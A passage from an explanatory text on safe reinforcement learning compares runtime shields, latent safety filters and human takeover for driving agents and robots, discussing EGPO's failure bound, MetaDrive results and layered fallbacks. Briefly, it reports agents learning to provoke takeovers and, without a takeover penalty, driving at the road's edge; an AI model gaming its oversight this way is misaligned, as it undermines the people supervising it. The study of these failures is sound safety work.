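A filter can meet the 1% limit and still be useless if it refuses nearly everything. Mootz and colleagues therefore sort recorded actions into groups that look alike to the filter and count the safe actions that share a group with an unsafe one. If 30% of the safe actions do, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least that 30% to block every recorded unsafe action.

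One study compared three designs in a simulated navigation task. A separate network trained only to recognise danger mixed up safe and unsafe actions the least. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the agent reach the most goals, probably because a world model trained only to predict can discard details that matter for safety.

### A guarantee for human takeover

Human takeover can have a guarantee too, if the overseer is reliable enough. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, describe a method called EGPO, in which a trained driving policy usually plays the overseer. It takes over whenever it would have been very unlikely to choose the agent's action itself. They give this bound:

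expected failures in training ≤ ε / (1 − γ) × [1 + 1/η + γK / (1 − γ)]

The left side discounts later failures by a factor of γ per step. The expert acts unsafely with probability at most ε in any state. It takes over when its own probability of choosing the agent's action is below η, and K measures how wide a range of actions the expert accepts.

With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the right side is 12,000 × ε. An expert that errs once in 1,000 steps gives a bound of 12 failures, compared with 0.1 if the expert did all the driving. The bound falls below one failure only if the expert errs less than once in 12,000 steps.

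The assumption about ε is strong because it covers every state in which the agent might hand over control. If the car on the line is at speed 3 with the obstacle 2 cells away, every action causes a crash, so ε is 1 there and the bound is uninformative. The theorem therefore assumes that the expert can still prevent a crash whenever the agent hands over. A shield computes whether that is possible. A human overseer who waits to see whether the agent will recover breaks the assumption in the same way.

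The proof also has a gap for continuous actions such as steering. It assumes the agent's probability for any action is at most 1, which is true when the agent picks from a list. A policy over steering angles has a probability density instead, which can be far higher than 1. An agent that always steers within one narrow, unsafe band could get past an expert that accepts a wide range of angles, and fail much more often than the formula allows.

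The method nevertheless worked well in MetaDrive. The agent had almost no collisions during training and then succeeded in 85% of test drives, compared with 86% for its expert. In a small trial on one map, a person replaced the trained expert. The training penalty was about 6 over 15,000 steps, and the agent then succeeded in 90% of test drives. A standard safe-learning method reached 94% after 185,000 steps, with a penalty of about 450, which is about six times as much per step.

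### Shields and people compared

A person needs much less preparation than a shield because they can recognise a bad lane change without anyone writing a rule against it. When Peng and colleagues replaced EGPO's takeover decision with hand-written rules about the distance to other cars and the road's edge, test success fell from 85% to 57%. Those rules used only the present distance, so a shield that also used speed might have done better. *AnySafe* (2025) reduces the preparation for latent filters by letting a user specify a new danger with a picture while the robot is running.

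Shields react far faster than people, and only software is fast enough for a danger that appears suddenly. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a filter checked an operator's commands to a humanoid robot and passed them on in under 6 milliseconds on average, and 22 at most. A car at 15 metres per second moves 9 centimetres in 6 milliseconds, and 32 metres in the time a supervising driver takes to respond on average.

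A person can handle unforeseen dangers better than a shield can. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that most runtime filters assume the hazards are already known, which is unrealistic in a home full of new objects. The M&M's test is a mild example, since the danger was still a spill and only the bag had changed. A person who was paying attention would notice a child reaching for a hot pan, even if no rule mentioned children or pans.

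A shield also needs most of its human labour at the start, for writing rules or labelling failures, and the same shield can then protect many policies, whereas a person has to supervise every training run. EGPO's 15,000 steps with a person correspond to about 50 minutes of driving, which is practical for one agent but not for hundreds.

The shield's design determines what the agent learns from being blocked. With a preemptive shield, the agent never tries the unsafe action, so it learns nothing about it. For a post-posed shield, Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The first penalizes the agent for the action it proposed, which discourages the action but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it. The second gives the proposed action the reward earned by its replacement. In the braking example, "speed up" would then seem just as good as "keep speed", so the agent would have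 no reason to stop proposing it. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

An agent can learn more from a person's takeover than from a shield's intervention, because the person shows it a good way out of the situation, while a shield may substitute any safe action. But the agent can learn to provoke takeovers, as it did under a scheme tried before PVP that rewarded takeovers. When Peng and colleagues removed EGPO's penalty for causing takeovers, the agent drove straight at the road's edge and failed every test drive.

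A policy could in principle learn more from a post-posed shield than it does now, because each correction yields a preference pair without taking a person's time. It could train on these pairs as PPL does on pairs from a person, but it would learn only to avoid danger, not to drive well.

### The shield first, then a person

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, combine the two. Their robot considers 8 or 16 possible action sequences at a time. A world model predicts each one's progress and risk up to two seconds ahead, and a fixed shield removes those that break the robot's physical limits. The learned predictions can change the order of the remaining options but can never bring back one that the shield has removed. If none remains, the robot works down a list:

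1. It stops, using a braking manoeuvre tested in advance.
2. It reverses to the last position from which it had a safe option.
3. It generates more candidate actions and checks them.
4. It asks a person to take control remotely, and saves the recording as possible training data.

In 600 simulated runs, adding the learned predictions to the shield raised task success by 7 percentage points. This result is about choosing among safe actions, not about the person's role.

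Stopping first gives the person time to respond, but it isn't always safe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a legged robot that freezes mid-stride and falls over. If help may arrive too late, the robot needs another way to wait safely.

After a filter stops a robot, a person may also have to get it moving again. In one trial of the electrical-switching robot, the filter's geometry check rejected the arm's position for 3,069 control cycles in a row. The arm held still until the operator requested a manual return.

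Both systems involve the person when the software finds no action it can approve. A danger missing from the shield's model would not stop the software from approving an action, so the robot would carry on without calling anyone. Adding a trigger for unfamiliar situations, like ThriftyDAgger's, would bring the person in for some of the dangers that engineers had not foreseen, while the shield continued to handle those in its model.
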